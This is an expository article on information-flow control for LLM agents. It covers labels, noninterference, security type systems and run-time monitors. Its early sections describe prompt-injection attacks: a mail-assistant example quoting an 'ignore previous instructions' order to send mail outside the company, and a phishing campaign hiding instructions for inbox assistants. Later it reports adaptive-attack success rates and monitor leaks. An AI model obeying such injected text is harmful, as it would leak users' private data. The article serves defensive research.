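# Information-flow guarantees for software that contains learned components

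## Labels, flows and learned components

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that governs where data may go after a program has read it. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels along as the program computes, and blocks any step that would send data where its label forbids. Researchers developed these methods for ordinary programs, in which a person or a compiler can inspect every step. Many systems now contain a neural network, which has no such steps to inspect. Researchers don't yet know how much of the older guarantees still holds for these systems, and the question is most pressing for assistants built on language models.

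### The mail assistant

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise recent mail about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One message in the mailbox comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the language model follows the attacker's instruction, a private message leaves the company.

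Attackers have used mail of this sort outside the laboratory. On 7 October 2026 the security firm Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign whose messages carried hidden instructions for assistants that summarise inboxes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The senders hid the instructions in HTML comments, invisible type, encoded data and zero-width characters. Barracuda also described an invoice with a hidden block that instructed the summarising system to add a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. The firm did not estimate how widespread the campaign was.

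Access control, the usual protection for files and mailboxes, determines who may open a resource or call a function. It is not enough here because the theft uses only permissions the assistant needs for its job. The assistant must be able to read mail to summarise it and send mail to deliver the summary. An administrator could stop this particular theft by letting the assistant send mail only to the manager's address. But the next task will need another recipient, and the restriction would not prevent the summary from including material the manager has no right to see.

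Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, explained that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation. Protecting a secret by access control alone would mean granting access only to programs that will not leak it, and access control cannot identify those programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the same point about assistants. Access control only allows or denies access, and the problem here arises after access has been granted.

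### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trusted. Labelled data enters the system at a source, such as the function that fetches mail, and leaves or causes an effect at a sink, such as the function that sends mail. The system needs a rule for everything that happens to the data between source and sink.

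Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), supplied the rule that the field still uses. Her model has a set of labels (she wrote "security classes") and a relation between them, "may flow to", which later authors write as ⊑. She argued that mere consistency gives this relation most of its structure:

- Data may always stay at its own label, because the assignment `a := a` is harmless.
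- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a program could do in two assignments what the policy forbids in one.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, the two labels permit exactly the same things, and one of them is redundant.

Programs also combine data, so the model needs a label for the result. This is the join, written A ⊔ B: the least restrictive label that covers both A and B. Each of the two may flow to the join, and any label that can receive both A and B can also receive A ⊔ B. A finite set of labels with this ordering, a lowest label and a join for every pair forms a lattice. The security rule then fits on one line. When a program computes a value from inputs a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, it must satisfy

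label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊑ label(b).

If b has a fixed label, the system checks the condition and refuses the step if the condition fails. If b's label can change, the system raises it until the condition holds. One of Denning's examples uses the military classification levels from unclassified to top secret, where the join of two levels is the higher one. In another, each label is a subset of {medical, financial, criminal}, and a document that draws on a medical and a financial record is labeled {medical, financial}.

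For mail, a set of permitted readers is the more natural label. Suppose the user is B and the manager is C. One thread about Project X went to A, B and C, and another went to B, C and D. Only people who may read both threads may read a text that draws on both, so the join is the intersection:

{A,B,C} ⊔ {B,C,D} = {A,B,C} ∩ {B,C,D} = {B,C}.

The summary may therefore go to the manager, but not to A, who never received the second thread, or to D, who never received the first. A label higher in this lattice has fewer permitted readers.

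Integrity mirrors confidentiality by restricting where data can come from instead of where it can go, an observation that Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Biba. With two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), the ordering is T ⊑ U, so T ⊔ U = U. A summary of twenty messages from colleagues and one from an outsider is therefore untrusted as a whole. A finer version labels each item with the set of people who could have written it. The join is then a union, so joining {A,B,C} with {B,C,D} gives {A,B,C,D}, everyone who might have contributed.

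An integrity label does not guarantee that data is correct, however. As Sabelfeld and Myers point out, a program can spoil data without any outside influence by computing it wrongly. A summary with the label T may therefore be bad even though no untrusted party influenced it.

A system can carry both labels as a pair and check them at the sink. Costa and colleagues' integrity check permits a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Their confidentiality check permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents. The theft in the mail example fails both checks. The confidentiality check alone would limit the damage but would not make the assistant safe, since an injected instruction could still cause it to send a misleading summary to the manager, who is a permitted reader.

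### Explicit and implicit flows

Information can pass from one variable to another in two ways. Let `cancelled` be a secret, true if the company is about to end Project X. An explicit flow copies the secret or computes on it:

```
note := cancelled
send(note, outsider)
```

An implicit flow passes the secret through the choice of which code runs:

```
note := false
if cancelled then note := true
```

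No line of the second program copies `cancelled`, but `note` ends up equal to it, so anyone who can read `note` learns the secret. The leak is harder to detect when `cancelled` is false, because the assignment inside the branch never executes. A monitor that checks only executed assignments detects no violation, but the reader of `note` still learns that the project will continue. Denning recognized this and required that the condition's label be allowed to flow to every variable that any branch could assign, whether or not that branch runs.

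Assistants have implicit flows too. If an assistant looks up a public page on redundancy law only when the mail mentions a cancellation, anyone watching the traffic to that page can infer the cancellation, even if the request contains none of the mail's text. Costa and colleagues knowingly leave such flows uncontrolled in their design. They judge that the stricter property of noninterference, under which changing the protected inputs changes nothing that a given observer sees, would come close to forbidding any publicly visible tool call after the assistant has read something confidential.

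Real policies also need deliberate exceptions. Declassification lowers the confidentiality label of data, as when the user approves sending the summary to a partner firm. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, as when the user confirms that a meeting date from an outsider's message may go into the calendar.

### Learned components and the agent loop

Denning's rule works only if someone can tell which inputs a value came from. In the short programs above, you can tell by reading the code. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour developers fitted to data, so no readable code states what it does. The main example here is a language model, which takes a text, called the context, and computes a continuation. Any part of the context may affect any part of the output. The model's source code describes the arithmetic but doesn't show how the fitted numbers affect the output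 for a particular message.

An agent is a program that lets such a model act. Costa and colleagues describe the usual design, the agent loop, which runs as follows for the mail task:

1. The application assembles the context from the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools (here, reading and sending mail) and the user's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, that is, a request to run an external function. In this case it is a request to read recent mail. The application decides whether to run it.
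3. The application runs the function and appends the result, the full text of the messages, to the context.
4. The application passes the whole extended context back to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final answer.

The planner is the part of the program that chooses the next step. In the basic design, it forwards everything to the model and carries out whatever tool call the model returns. Each entry in the context has a role, such as user or tool, but the application joins all entries into a single string before the model receives them. So after step 3, that string contains both the attacker's sentence and the user's request.

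Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text in the data an agent reads as if it were an instruction. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) model each response as a random sample from a distribution that depends on the entire conversation so far. On this description, an injected sentence only has to make the tool call the attacker wants likely enough, which requires no software bug.

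Costa and colleagues assume an attacker with fairly modest powers, who can write some of the data that tools fetch, for example by sending the user an email, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. They also assume that the user, the developer's instructions and the model are trustworthy, and that nobody outside sees the exchanges with the model.

### Why filters and training give probabilities

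Most deployed defences rely on the model, or a second model, to recognise the attack. A filter flags incoming text that looks like an injection, for example, or training teaches the model to prioritise the user's instructions over those in a fetched document. Both depend on a learned judgement about content, and Garby and colleagues call the result an arms race, in which every detector leads to a new way of evading it.

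Adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises after seeing how the defended system responds, often get past defences against prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared them with fixed attack texts. On one small open model, Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% for fixed texts and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that rearrange the prompt, one by marking the trusted text with special delimiters and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. An automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight published defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

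Stronger models lower these numbers, and the drop can be large for a single attempt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would reach about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so attacks presumably kept failing on some of the test cases. This robustness is real, but it offers little reassurance to a company with many mailboxes, since an attacker can send more emails at almost no cost. The same paper quotes OpenAI's view that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

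Removing the randomness would not help either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that a deterministic model can still produce a forbidden action when an attacker changes the input.

Where a check runs seems to matter more than how sophisticated it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't prove that the check is secure, but people can read ordinary code and sometimes prove things about it.

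### The open problem

Information-flow control also puts its checks in ordinary code, and it can do so without assuming anything about how the model works. Apart from what the model absorbed in training, its output can depend only on what is in the context. The join of all labels in the context is therefore a safe label for the output, whatever the model's learned parameters are. Costa and colleagues use this rule in their basic design.

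This approach is too restrictive for the mail assistant. Once the attacker's message enters the context, the context is untrusted, and so is every tool call that the model then produces. The integrity check therefore blocks the mail to the attacker, but also the summary that the user wanted to send to the manager. Restrictive labels also accumulate in ordinary programs, where this is called label creep, but a component that mixes all its inputs makes the problem far worse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the propagation of labels through language models as unsolved, with the join of all input labels as the only safe choice at present. The open problem is to prove that secrets do not reach the wrong sinks, and that untrusted data does not steer protected actions, in a system that can still send the summary.

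The general form of this problem is older than language-model agents. In 2015 the non-profit Future of Life Institute circulated *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. Its section on verification began with seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. The survey proposed building AI systems on such foundations and verifying their designs too, by combining guarantees about individual components into properties of the whole. It found the theory for this lacking, and learning made the problem harder. Statistical learning theory bounds how a learning algorithm will perform, but mostly under unrealistic conditions, and even then meaningful bounds need prohibitively large samples. The survey therefore listed among its long-term priorities a theory of "extending verifiable properties from components to entire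 systems", perhaps with techniques designed for learning agents. It suggested that such a theory could allow certain kinds of safety guarantee even for very large systems.

Information-flow control is one attempt at a theory of that kind, and it is unusual because it requires no theorem about the learned component. A caution in the same survey still applies to it. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements", and it offers no protection when the assumptions are false. For the mail assistant, one assumption is that the labels are correct at the source. In the phishing sample that Barracuda examined, the sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, and the message carried a trusted spam score. A rule that labelled mail as trusted when it appeared to come from inside the organisation would have marked that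 message T.

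## Noninterference, the property to be proved

Denning's rule determines which steps a system blocks, but following the rule does not by itself prove that the system prevents leaks of secret data. That proof requires a separate definition of secrecy that refers only to what an observer can see. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied the standard definition, noninterference.

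The definition of noninterference models a computer as a deterministic machine shared by several users, some with high clearance and others with low. Each command moves the machine to a new state, and what a user sees depends on the state. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for any history of commands, deleting everything the high users typed would not change the outputs the low users see.

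This definition is appealing largely because it has no list of forbidden channels. Suppose a high user fills the shared disk, and a low user's attempt to save a file then fails. The save would have succeeded without the high user's commands, so the machine violates the property even though nobody copied a secret.

The original version covers only the commands that high users issue, so it does not protect a secret file that was on the machine from the start. The machine could print that file to everyone and still satisfy the definition.

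### The form used for programs

For programs, researchers compare starting states instead of command histories. Call a variable low if the observer may read it and high otherwise, and write s₁ =ʟ s₂ when two states agree on every low variable. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the condition in this form:

if s₁ =ʟ s₂, and the program takes s₁ to s₁′ and s₂ to s₂′, then s₁′ =ʟ s₂′.

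Noninterference must hold for every pair of starting states. If there are more than two labels, it must also hold for every observer, where "low" means whatever that observer may read.

Take the earlier program that passes `cancelled` to `note` through a branch. Start it once with `cancelled` true and once with it false. The two starting states look the same to someone who can read only `note`, and the two final states do not, so the program fails. By contrast, the following program passes:

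```
if cancelled then note := false else note := false
```

Denning's rule still rejects this program if `note` has a fixed public label, because the condition is secret. So the rule can be stricter than noninterference, and it rejects some harmless programs. That is acceptable in a proof, where the rule only has to imply noninterference.

The integrity version requires that two starting states that differ only in untrusted data lead to the same trusted outputs. For the mail assistant, the two states could be mailboxes that are identical except for the outsider's message. The text of the summary may differ, since it is supposed to reflect the mailbox, and the policy can label it untrusted. But the recipient and the decision to send must be the same. An injected instruction that redirects the mail or stops the summary from going out would violate this condition.

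### Why one run is never enough

Suppose a tester runs a program with `cancelled` true and finds `note` true at the end. The program might have copied the secret, `cancelled`, into `note`, or it might always write "true", and the tester can't tell which from this run.

Clarkson and Schneider made this observation precise. They call the sequence of states in one execution a trace, and model a system as the set of all its traces. A trace property is a condition that each trace meets or fails on its own, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". A monitor can detect a violation of that condition during a single run. Whether a trace is acceptable under noninterference depends on the system's other traces, so noninterference is a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of traces.

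Two runs that look the same to the observer at the start but different at the end are enough to show that a deterministic program violates noninterference. Confirming the property by testing would require trying every possible secret. A single 32-bit secret would need about 4.3 billion runs for each public input, and exhaustive testing is infeasible for a secret as large as a mailbox.

A proof can cover all pairs at once. One method, which Clarkson and Schneider credit to Barthe and colleagues, joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables:

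```
note  := false;  if cancelled  then note  := true
note' := false;  if cancelled' then note' := true
```

The question is now whether `note` equals `note'` at the end for every pair of secrets. This is a property of single runs of the longer program, so the usual methods for proving programs correct apply. Here they can differ, because one secret may be true and the other false. Clarkson and Schneider generalised the method to any property whose violations always show up in some fixed number k of runs, by using k copies of the program.

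The method also shows where a learned component causes difficulty. If the program calls a language model, the combined program contains two calls. A proof can assume that the two calls have the same distribution of answers when they receive the same context, but no useful assumption is available about how the answers are related when the contexts differ.

### Termination and time

The condition above compares final states, so it has no force when a run never reaches one. Researchers have strengthened it in stages, according to what they assume the observer can notice:

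| Variant | Required of two runs that start alike for the observer | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Termination-insensitive | If both finish, the observer sees the same result | Whether the program finishes |
| Termination-sensitive | In addition, either both finish or neither does | How long the program takes |
| Timing-sensitive | The observer sees the same results at the same times | Anything outside the model, such as power use |
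| Probabilistic | Every possible observation is equally likely in both | Termination and timing, unless they count as observations |

The program `while cancelled do skip` passes the termination-insensitive test, although it hangs exactly when the project is about to end. A program that runs once and reports only at the end leaks at most one bit this way, which was long the usual excuse for tolerating the leak.

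In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit through its termination behaviour. For example, a program can count up from zero, print a character at each step, and hang when the count reaches the secret. An observer learns the secret by counting the characters. The researchers found that such a program leaks a 32-bit integer in under six seconds. Each additional bit doubles the time, so this attack can extract a salary or a PIN but would take too long to extract a long random key.

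Repeated runs can also reveal a whole secret. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a case in CaMeL, a defence that tracks labels while an agent's code runs. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL's monitor runs inside a retry loop that CaMeL does not track. An attacker who can trigger retries learns one bit from each, and eventually the whole secret.

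Termination-sensitive noninterference closes the termination channel, but it is harder to verify. A run that hasn't finished might still finish later, so no finite observation proves a violation. Clarkson and Schneider's method of copies doesn't apply here because it relies on violations that show up in finite time.

A program can pass both termination tests and still leak a secret through timing, for example by pausing for ten seconds only when `cancelled` is true. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* notes that published attacks through timing and termination channels work in practice, and predicts that attackers will use them more as defenders close other routes. The observer may not need a clock. If two threads write to the same public variable, and a secret determines how long one of them takes, the final value reveals something about which thread wrote last, and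 therefore about the secret. Smith's *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* recounts that earlier checking rules for such programs prevented this leak only by banning secret variables from loop conditions.

No version of noninterference covers every channel through which information can leak. In a lecture, Chong lists execution time, heat, noise and exhausted resources as covert channels. A proof of noninterference therefore always assumes a particular observer, and one who can measure more may learn more.

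### Components that answer at random

For a language model that samples its answers, the two-run comparison needs adjusting, and two natural adjustments go wrong.

One way to define noninterference for a system that makes random choices is to require the same set of possible outputs whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that chooses among printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit h. Both outputs are possible whatever h is, so the system passes. But if it makes the three choices equally often, its output equals h two times out of three. For a language model, this test would detect almost no leaks, because unrestricted sampling gives nearly every string some chance of appearing.

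The other adjustment is to require that the system look deterministic to the observer. Zdancewic and Myers developed this condition for concurrent programs in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*. It is safe but too strict for this purpose, because it rejects a program that publishes a fair coin toss even if the program contains no secret.

If two starting states look alike to the observer, probabilistic noninterference requires every sequence of observations to have the same probability from both.

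Suppose an outsider asks the assistant whether the Project X team is free in May. It answers "yes" with probability 0.6 if the company is about to cancel the project and 0.5 if it is not. Either answer could occur in either case, so no single answer proves anything. The property fails all the same, because 0.6 is not 0.5. An outsider who began with even odds on a cancellation would, after a "yes", put it at

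0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%,

and after a "no" at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 44%. On average, one answer carries about 0.007 of a bit.

That is very little, but it adds up over repeated questions. If the outsider can ask a hundred times and the answers are independent, the expected number of "yes" answers is 60 if the secret is "cancelled" and 50 if it is not. An outsider who guesses "cancelled" when there are at least 55 "yes" answers, and "not cancelled" otherwise, is right about 84% of the time. With a thousand questions and a threshold of 550, the guess is right more than 99.9% of the time.

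Testing cannot prove that a model satisfies probabilistic noninterference, because no number of runs can show that two probabilities are equal. The number of runs needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so telling 0.501 from 0.500 takes roughly ten thousand times as many runs as telling 0.6 from 0.5. If the secret is in the model's context, there is little reason to expect the probabilities to be equal. A proof has to rest on something other than testing, such as the fact that the secret was never in the context. Garby and colleagues prove a termination-insensitive form of probabilistic noninterference for agents.

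### Explicit secrecy

Many deployed tools aim for something easier. Taint tracking, which Perl and Ruby have built in, follows explicit flows and ignores implicit ones. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, asked what such a tool actually guarantees. Their answer, which builds on an earlier definition by Volpano, runs as follows for a simple language:

1. Run the program from some starting state and record the assignments and outputs it executes.
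2. Drop the branch conditions, which leaves a straight-line program.
3. Run that straight-line program from every possible starting state. Its outputs must be the same for any two states that agree on the low variables.

The program satisfies explicit secrecy if this holds for every run in step 1. Schoepe and colleagues give this example, where h is secret:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2
out l
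```

One run reduces to `l := 1; out l` and the other to `l := 2; out l`. Each prints a constant, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who sees the output still learns whether h is zero. A loop that branches on each bit of h and prints 1 or 0 accordingly also satisfies explicit secrecy, even though it reveals all of h.

Explicit secrecy accepts programs that noninterference rejects in cases like these, but it also rejects some that noninterference accepts. The program `if h = 0 then out h else out 0` always prints 0, so it satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because the run with h = 0 executes `out h`, and explicit secrecy considers only the commands a run executes, not the tests that led to them.

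The value of explicit secrecy depends on who wrote the code and on what the designer counts as data and what as control. In ordinary code, leaks through branches are mostly accidental, but Schoepe and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who writes the code can deliberately leak that way. The property holds trivially if everything counts as control, and it becomes a form of noninterference if everything counts as data. In an agent, a designer would naturally treat a call to the model as a computation on data, so that everything in the context flows explicitly into the answer. If the program then chooses a tool by branching on that answer, the choice is control, and explicit secrecy ignores what the choice reveals. Costa and colleagues leave such flows uncontrolled, which has this effect.

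### A password, a ciphertext and an average

Three ordinary programs show how demanding full noninterference is.

A password checker compares a public guess with a secret password and reports whether they match. If two starting states have the same guess but different passwords, one of which matches, the reports differ, so the checker violates noninterference. Any useful checker must violate it, because the answer has to depend on the password. Yet a wrong guess at a random six-digit PIN rules out only one of a million possibilities. Explicit secrecy doesn't solve this problem either. A checker that branches on the comparison and prints a fixed message in each branch satisfies it, while one that prints the result of the comparison directly does not, although both reveal the same information.

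The next program encrypts a secret message with a secret key and publishes the result. If the key stays fixed and the message changes, the ciphertext must change too, or the recipient could not recover the message, so the program fails the two-state test. It can still pass the probabilistic version. Suppose the message is one bit, the key is a fair coin toss that the program uses only once, and the ciphertext is 0 if the two agree and 1 otherwise. The ciphertext is then 0 with probability one half whatever the message was, so the program passes. Clarkson and Schneider show that this equality of distributions, which cryptographers call perfect indistinguishability, is itself a hyperproperty. Everyday ciphers don't achieve it, because they reuse a short key for long messages. They rely on the attacker's limited computing power, which the definitions so far don't take into account.

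Finally, a program publishes the average salary at a company. Changing any one salary changes the average, so the program violates noninterference. How much this matters depends on the number of employees. If there are five and the average is 52,000, someone who knows that the other four earn 200,000 between them can work out that the fifth earns 60,000. Hardly anyone would know enough to do this at a company with fifty thousand employees.

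Noninterference does not distinguish between the two companies, or between the password checker and a program that prints the password. Any dependence violates it, however small and whether or not someone intended it. A proof of noninterference is therefore very strong, but a failure shows only that some information gets through, which may be the purpose of the program. The integrity version is equally strict, and rules out even the outsider's meeting date that the user wants in the calendar. Practical systems therefore prove noninterference except for stated declassifications and endorsements.

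## Enforcing the property in a programming language

A compiler can check a program's text once, before anyone runs it, without having to run the program on every pair of secrets, which would be impossible. Denning proposed such a check but argued only informally that it worked. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) recast the check as a type system and proved that every program the system accepts satisfies noninterference. According to Sabelfeld and Myers, this was the first explicit link between an automatic check and a definition of security based on program behavior.

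Earlier proofs used labels that were attached to values at run time and updated by Denning's conditions, and showed that the compile-time check agreed with these labels. Volpano and colleagues objected that such a proof does not show that the labels are correct. Their theorem is about ordinary runs, in which values have no labels.

### The typing rules

A type system is a set of rules that give each part of a program a type, based on the types of its smaller parts. Ordinary types separate numbers from text, so the compiler can reject code that multiplies a number by a name. A security type system separates data by label in the same way. The programmer gives every variable a fixed label. As the compiler checks the code, it also tracks a program-counter label (pc), which is the label of the data that determines whether the current line runs. The pc starts at the lowest label.

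The version below, with an explicit pc, follows Sabelfeld and Myers. It is equivalent to the original, in which each command has a type that limits which variables it may assign.

- **Expressions.** A constant has the lowest label and a variable has its declared label. A compound expression such as `a + b` has the join of the labels of its parts.
- **Assignment.** The compiler accepts `x := e` if label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x).
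- **Sequence.** It accepts two commands in a row if it accepts each of them under the current pc.
- **Conditionals.** For `if e then c₁ else c₂`, it raises pc to pc ⊔ label(e), checks both branches under the raised label, and then restores the old pc.
- **Loops.** For `while e do c`, it does the same with the body of the loop.

In the assignment rule, label(e) covers explicit flows and pc covers implicit ones. Restoring the old pc after a conditional is safe because the next line runs no matter which branch the program took.

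Here are the rules applied to a program in which `cancelled` and `plan` are secret (H) and `count` is public (L):

```
count := 0             pc = L    L ⊔ L ⊑ L   holds
if cancelled           the condition is H, so pc rises to H
  then plan := 1       pc = H    L ⊔ H ⊑ H   holds
  else plan := 2       pc = H    L ⊔ H ⊑ H   holds
count := count + 1     pc = L    L ⊔ L ⊑ L   holds
```

The compiler accepts it. The program branches on a secret, but both branches write only to a secret variable, and the public counter goes up either way. The program that leaks `cancelled` through the public variable `note` fails on its last line:

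```
note := false          pc = L    L ⊔ L ⊑ L   holds
if cancelled           the condition is H, so pc rises to H
  then note := true    pc = H    L ⊔ H ⊑ L   fails
```

The constant `true` is public, so the failure comes entirely from pc. The compiler can reject the program without checking whether the company has cancelled anything.

The same rules protect integrity if T replaces L and U replaces H. Suppose `recipient` is trusted and `subject` comes from an outsider's message. The line `if subject = "urgent" then recipient := deputy` fails, because the assignment runs under pc = U and U may not flow to T. The outsider therefore cannot choose who receives the summary, even from a list of trusted names.

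Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, extends the rules to functions. A function's type includes a label that is a lower bound on its effects, and a program may call the function only where pc may flow to that label. For example, the assistant's lookup of redundancy law has a public effect but depends on confidential mail, so the call has pc = H and the compiler rejects it. The compiler needs only the lookup function's type for this check, not its code. Sabelfeld and Myers stress that parts that pass type checking separately combine into a secure whole, provided their types agree where they meet. For information flow, at least, this extends a property from components to a system, as the Future of Life Institute hoped in its survey.

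### Why the rules are sound

The theorem is that every accepted program satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference. The proof compares two terminating runs that start with the same values in their low variables, using two lemmas.

The *simple security* lemma states that an expression with label L contains only variables with label L. This follows from the rule for expressions, since a single H variable would raise the join to H. A low expression therefore has the same value in any two states that agree on the low variables.

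Code that passes the check under pc = H assigns only to H variables (the *confinement* lemma), so it leaves every low variable unchanged. The lemma follows from the assignment rule, because pc must flow to the label of the assigned variable, and nothing inside a branch lowers pc below its value on entry.

The proof then goes through the kinds of command and compares the two runs at each:

1. At an assignment to a low variable, the expression on the right must be low. By simple security it has the same value in both runs, so the low variables still agree. An assignment to a high variable does not affect them.
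2. At a conditional with a low condition, both runs take the same branch. The branch is a smaller program, for which the proof has already established the result.
3. At a conditional with a high condition, the runs may take different branches. Both branches passed the check under pc = H, so by confinement neither writes to a low variable, and the low variables agree afterwards because they agreed before.
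4. A loop with a low condition repeats equally often in both runs. One with a high condition may repeat a different number of times, but its body writes to no low variable.

In the last case, one run might loop forever while the other finishes, so the theorem covers only pairs in which both runs finish.

Because the theorem refers to ordinary runs, it can justify rules that look wrong at first. Volpano and colleagues let a program create a public local variable inside a secret branch and set it to 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. The variable then depends on the secret, but the flow is harmless because the variable exists only inside the branch, and confinement prevents the program from copying it to any public variable outside.

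The original language had only integers, assignments, conditionals, loops and local variables. Volpano and colleagues found that they could add arrays and procedures with small changes to the proof. Adding a random-number generator makes the theorem fail, because if `z` is public, `z := rand()` can give different results in two runs from the same state, even though the program contains no secret. A call to a language model that samples its answers has the same effect, so a proof about agents needs the probabilistic definition. An operator that converts untrusted values to trusted ones also invalidates the theorem, and Volpano and colleagues thought it hard to describe what the check would still guarantee.

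### Monitors and the branch that did not run

A monitor performs similar checks while the program runs. It stores a label with every value and gives each result the join of the labels of its inputs. It also keeps its own pc, which it raises when the program enters a branch and restores when the program leaves it.

A run-time monitor works well if variables have fixed labels, as in the type system. Before each assignment, the monitor tests the same condition as the typing rule and stops the program if the condition fails. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, cite an earlier proof that such a monitor guarantees termination-insensitive noninterference and is more permissive than the type system. For example, if `debug` is public, the compiler rejects `if debug then note := cancelled`, but the monitor lets the program finish whenever `debug` is false,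 because the leaking assignment never executes.

Fixed labels are inconvenient because someone has to choose one for every temporary variable. *Boosting the Permissiveness of Dynamic Information-Flow Tracking by Testing*, by Birgisson, Hedin and Sabelfeld, explains that if labels can change, the policy needs to mention only sources and sinks, and each variable takes the label of whatever the program last stored in it. The obvious rule is to give `x` the label label(e) ⊔ pc after `x := e`.

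That rule is unsound. Let `h` be secret and let `y` and `z` start as public variables with the value true:

```
if h then y := false
if y then z := false
```

The monitor assigns these values and labels in the two possible runs:

| After | Run with h = false | Run with h = true |
|---|---|---|
| the start | y = true (L), z = true (L) | y = true (L), z = true (L) |
| `if h then y := false` | y = true (L), z = true (L) | y = false (H), z = true (L) |
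| `if y then z := false` | y = true (L), z = false (L) | y = false (H), z = true (L) |

At the end, `z` equals `h` in both runs, and its label is public both times. When `h` was true, the monitor raised the label of `y`. When `h` was false, the assignment to `y` did not happen, so `y` stayed public even though its value showed that `h` was false. The program then branched on `y`, which was still labelled public, and copied that information into `z`.

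Garby and colleagues recount that the example goes back to Fenton and that Denning rewrote it as conventional code. They found the same flaw in CaMeL's monitor. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) calls a variable such as `y` partially leaked, because it carries secret information in both runs but has a secret label in only one.

Sabelfeld and Myers describe a crude remedy, which is never to lower pc again once the program has branched on a secret. Every value the program reads afterwards counts as secret. This closes the leak, but a mail assistant that had branched once on a confidential message could not send anything public for the rest of the run.

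### No-sensitive-upgrade

In *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (2009), Austin and Flanagan presented a monitor that handles implicit flows with a run-time check alone. The rule, known as no-sensitive-upgrade, adds one condition to an assignment `x := e`:

pc ⊑ current label of x.

If the condition holds, the monitor stores the new value and labels it label(e) ⊔ pc. Otherwise, it stops the program. A program under secret control can therefore change variables that are already secret but cannot turn a public variable into a secret one.

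In Fenton's example, the run with `h` true stops at `y := false`, because pc is H and `y` is still L. The run with `h` false finishes with `z` false. All runs that finish now agree on `z`, as termination-insensitive noninterference requires. An observer who notices the stop still learns `h` through the termination channel, which the definition does not rule out.

The repair works because labels no longer depend on the secret. Whether or not a secret branch ran, variables that were public before it are still public and keep their old values, and secret variables are still secret. By stopping the program, the monitor enforces at run time what the confinement lemma proves in advance. Designers can also build such checks into a processor. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) proves noninterference for a model of a machine with a purely dynamic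 monitor for machine code.

The price is that the monitor also stops harmless programs, such as this one:

```
y := true
if h then y := false
y := true
send(y, outsider)
```

The outsider always receives "true" and learns nothing from it. The monitor still stops the program on the second line when `h` is true. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that it would stop there even if the program never used `y` again. An assistant that sets a scratch variable while processing a confidential thread could fail for this reason alone.

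Austin and Flanagan's later rule, permissive-upgrade, stops programs later. When a program assigns to a public variable in code whose execution depends on a secret, the monitor gives the new value a third label, P, for partially leaked. The program may keep or overwrite a P value, but the monitor stops the program if it branches on one. The harmless program above now finishes, because its third line replaces the P value with a public constant. The monitor lets Fenton's program execute `y := false` but stops it at `if y`. Austin and Flanagan proved that permissive-upgrade never stops a run that no-sensitive-upgrade would let finish.

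A programmer can also avoid stops by raising labels early. If Fenton's program marks `y` and `z` as secret before it tests `h`, both labels are H in both runs. No label then needs upgrading inside a branch, and the program finishes with `z` correctly labelled. Finding the right places for these upgrades is tedious and requires the programmer to think about the monitor as well as the program. Birgisson and colleagues automated the search by running the monitored program on random test inputs and inserting an upgrade wherever it stopped. The monitor stays on after testing, so a case the tests missed causes an unnecessary stop rather than a leak.

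### Before the run or during it

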